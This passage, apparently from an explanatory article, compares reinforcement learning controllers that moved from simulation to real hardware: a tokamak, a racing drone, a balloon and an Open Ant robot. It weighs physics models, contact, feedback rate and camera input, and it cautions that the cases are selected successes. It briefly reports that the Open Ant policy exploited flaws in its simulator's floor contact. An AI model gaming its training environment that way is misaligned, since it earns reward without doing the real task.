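| Tokamak | Magnetic fields and balance of forces | No moving parts | Magnetic and electrical measurements | About 2 cm |
| Racing drone | Flight equations, corrected with real flights | Only in a crash | Estimated position and speed, next gate | Less than the width of a gate |
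| Open Ant | Rigid parts with simplified contact | At every step | Joint angles, body motion and direction | A stumble costs little |

Well-understood physics seems to help. Established equations describe most of the relevant behavior of the tokamak and the balloon, and a few uncertain parameters can represent the rest. The drone's aerodynamics were harder to model, so modeling them required real flight data.

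Physical contact is the clearest source of trouble. Of the four, only the Open Ant was reported to exploit its simulator, and it did so in its contact with the floor. TwinRL's robot arm, which had to push blocks into tight slots, needed further training on the real robot. The drone touched nothing when it flew well, and most of its defeats began with a collision.

All four policies also receive feedback often enough to correct small errors before they build up. The rate they need depends on how fast the system changes. A balloon drifts slowly enough that one decision every few minutes is sufficient. The TCV controller made 10,000 decisions a second, and the fastest instability in the experiments still grew almost threefold in about seven decisions.

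A simulator can be less accurate when the task tolerates error. A balloon can be 40 kilometres off target and still earn the full reward, and the robotic fish reached many of its targets even though its simulator didn't model the wake. Where the tolerance was small, the researchers took more measurements. The drone needed corrections based on 50 seconds of data, and the driving study's best policy on the road was trained with the more detailed car model.

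None of the four policies had to interpret raw camera images. The drone had a camera, but separate software reduced the images to a position and a speed. Not having to interpret raw images may matter as much as the physics. Camera images alone were enough to make the Breakout agent fail, although its game involved no physical contact.

This pattern comes from selected successes and has not been tested as a rule. These projects are well known because they worked, and failed transfers are less likely to be published. To estimate how much each feature matters, researchers would need to count the failures on systems with the same features. The effects of the features are also hard to separate from other causes. All four teams measured their systems carefully, and the Loon, tokamak and drone teams had experts who knew which errors to expect, so a less experienced team could fail on a system with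 all the favourable features.
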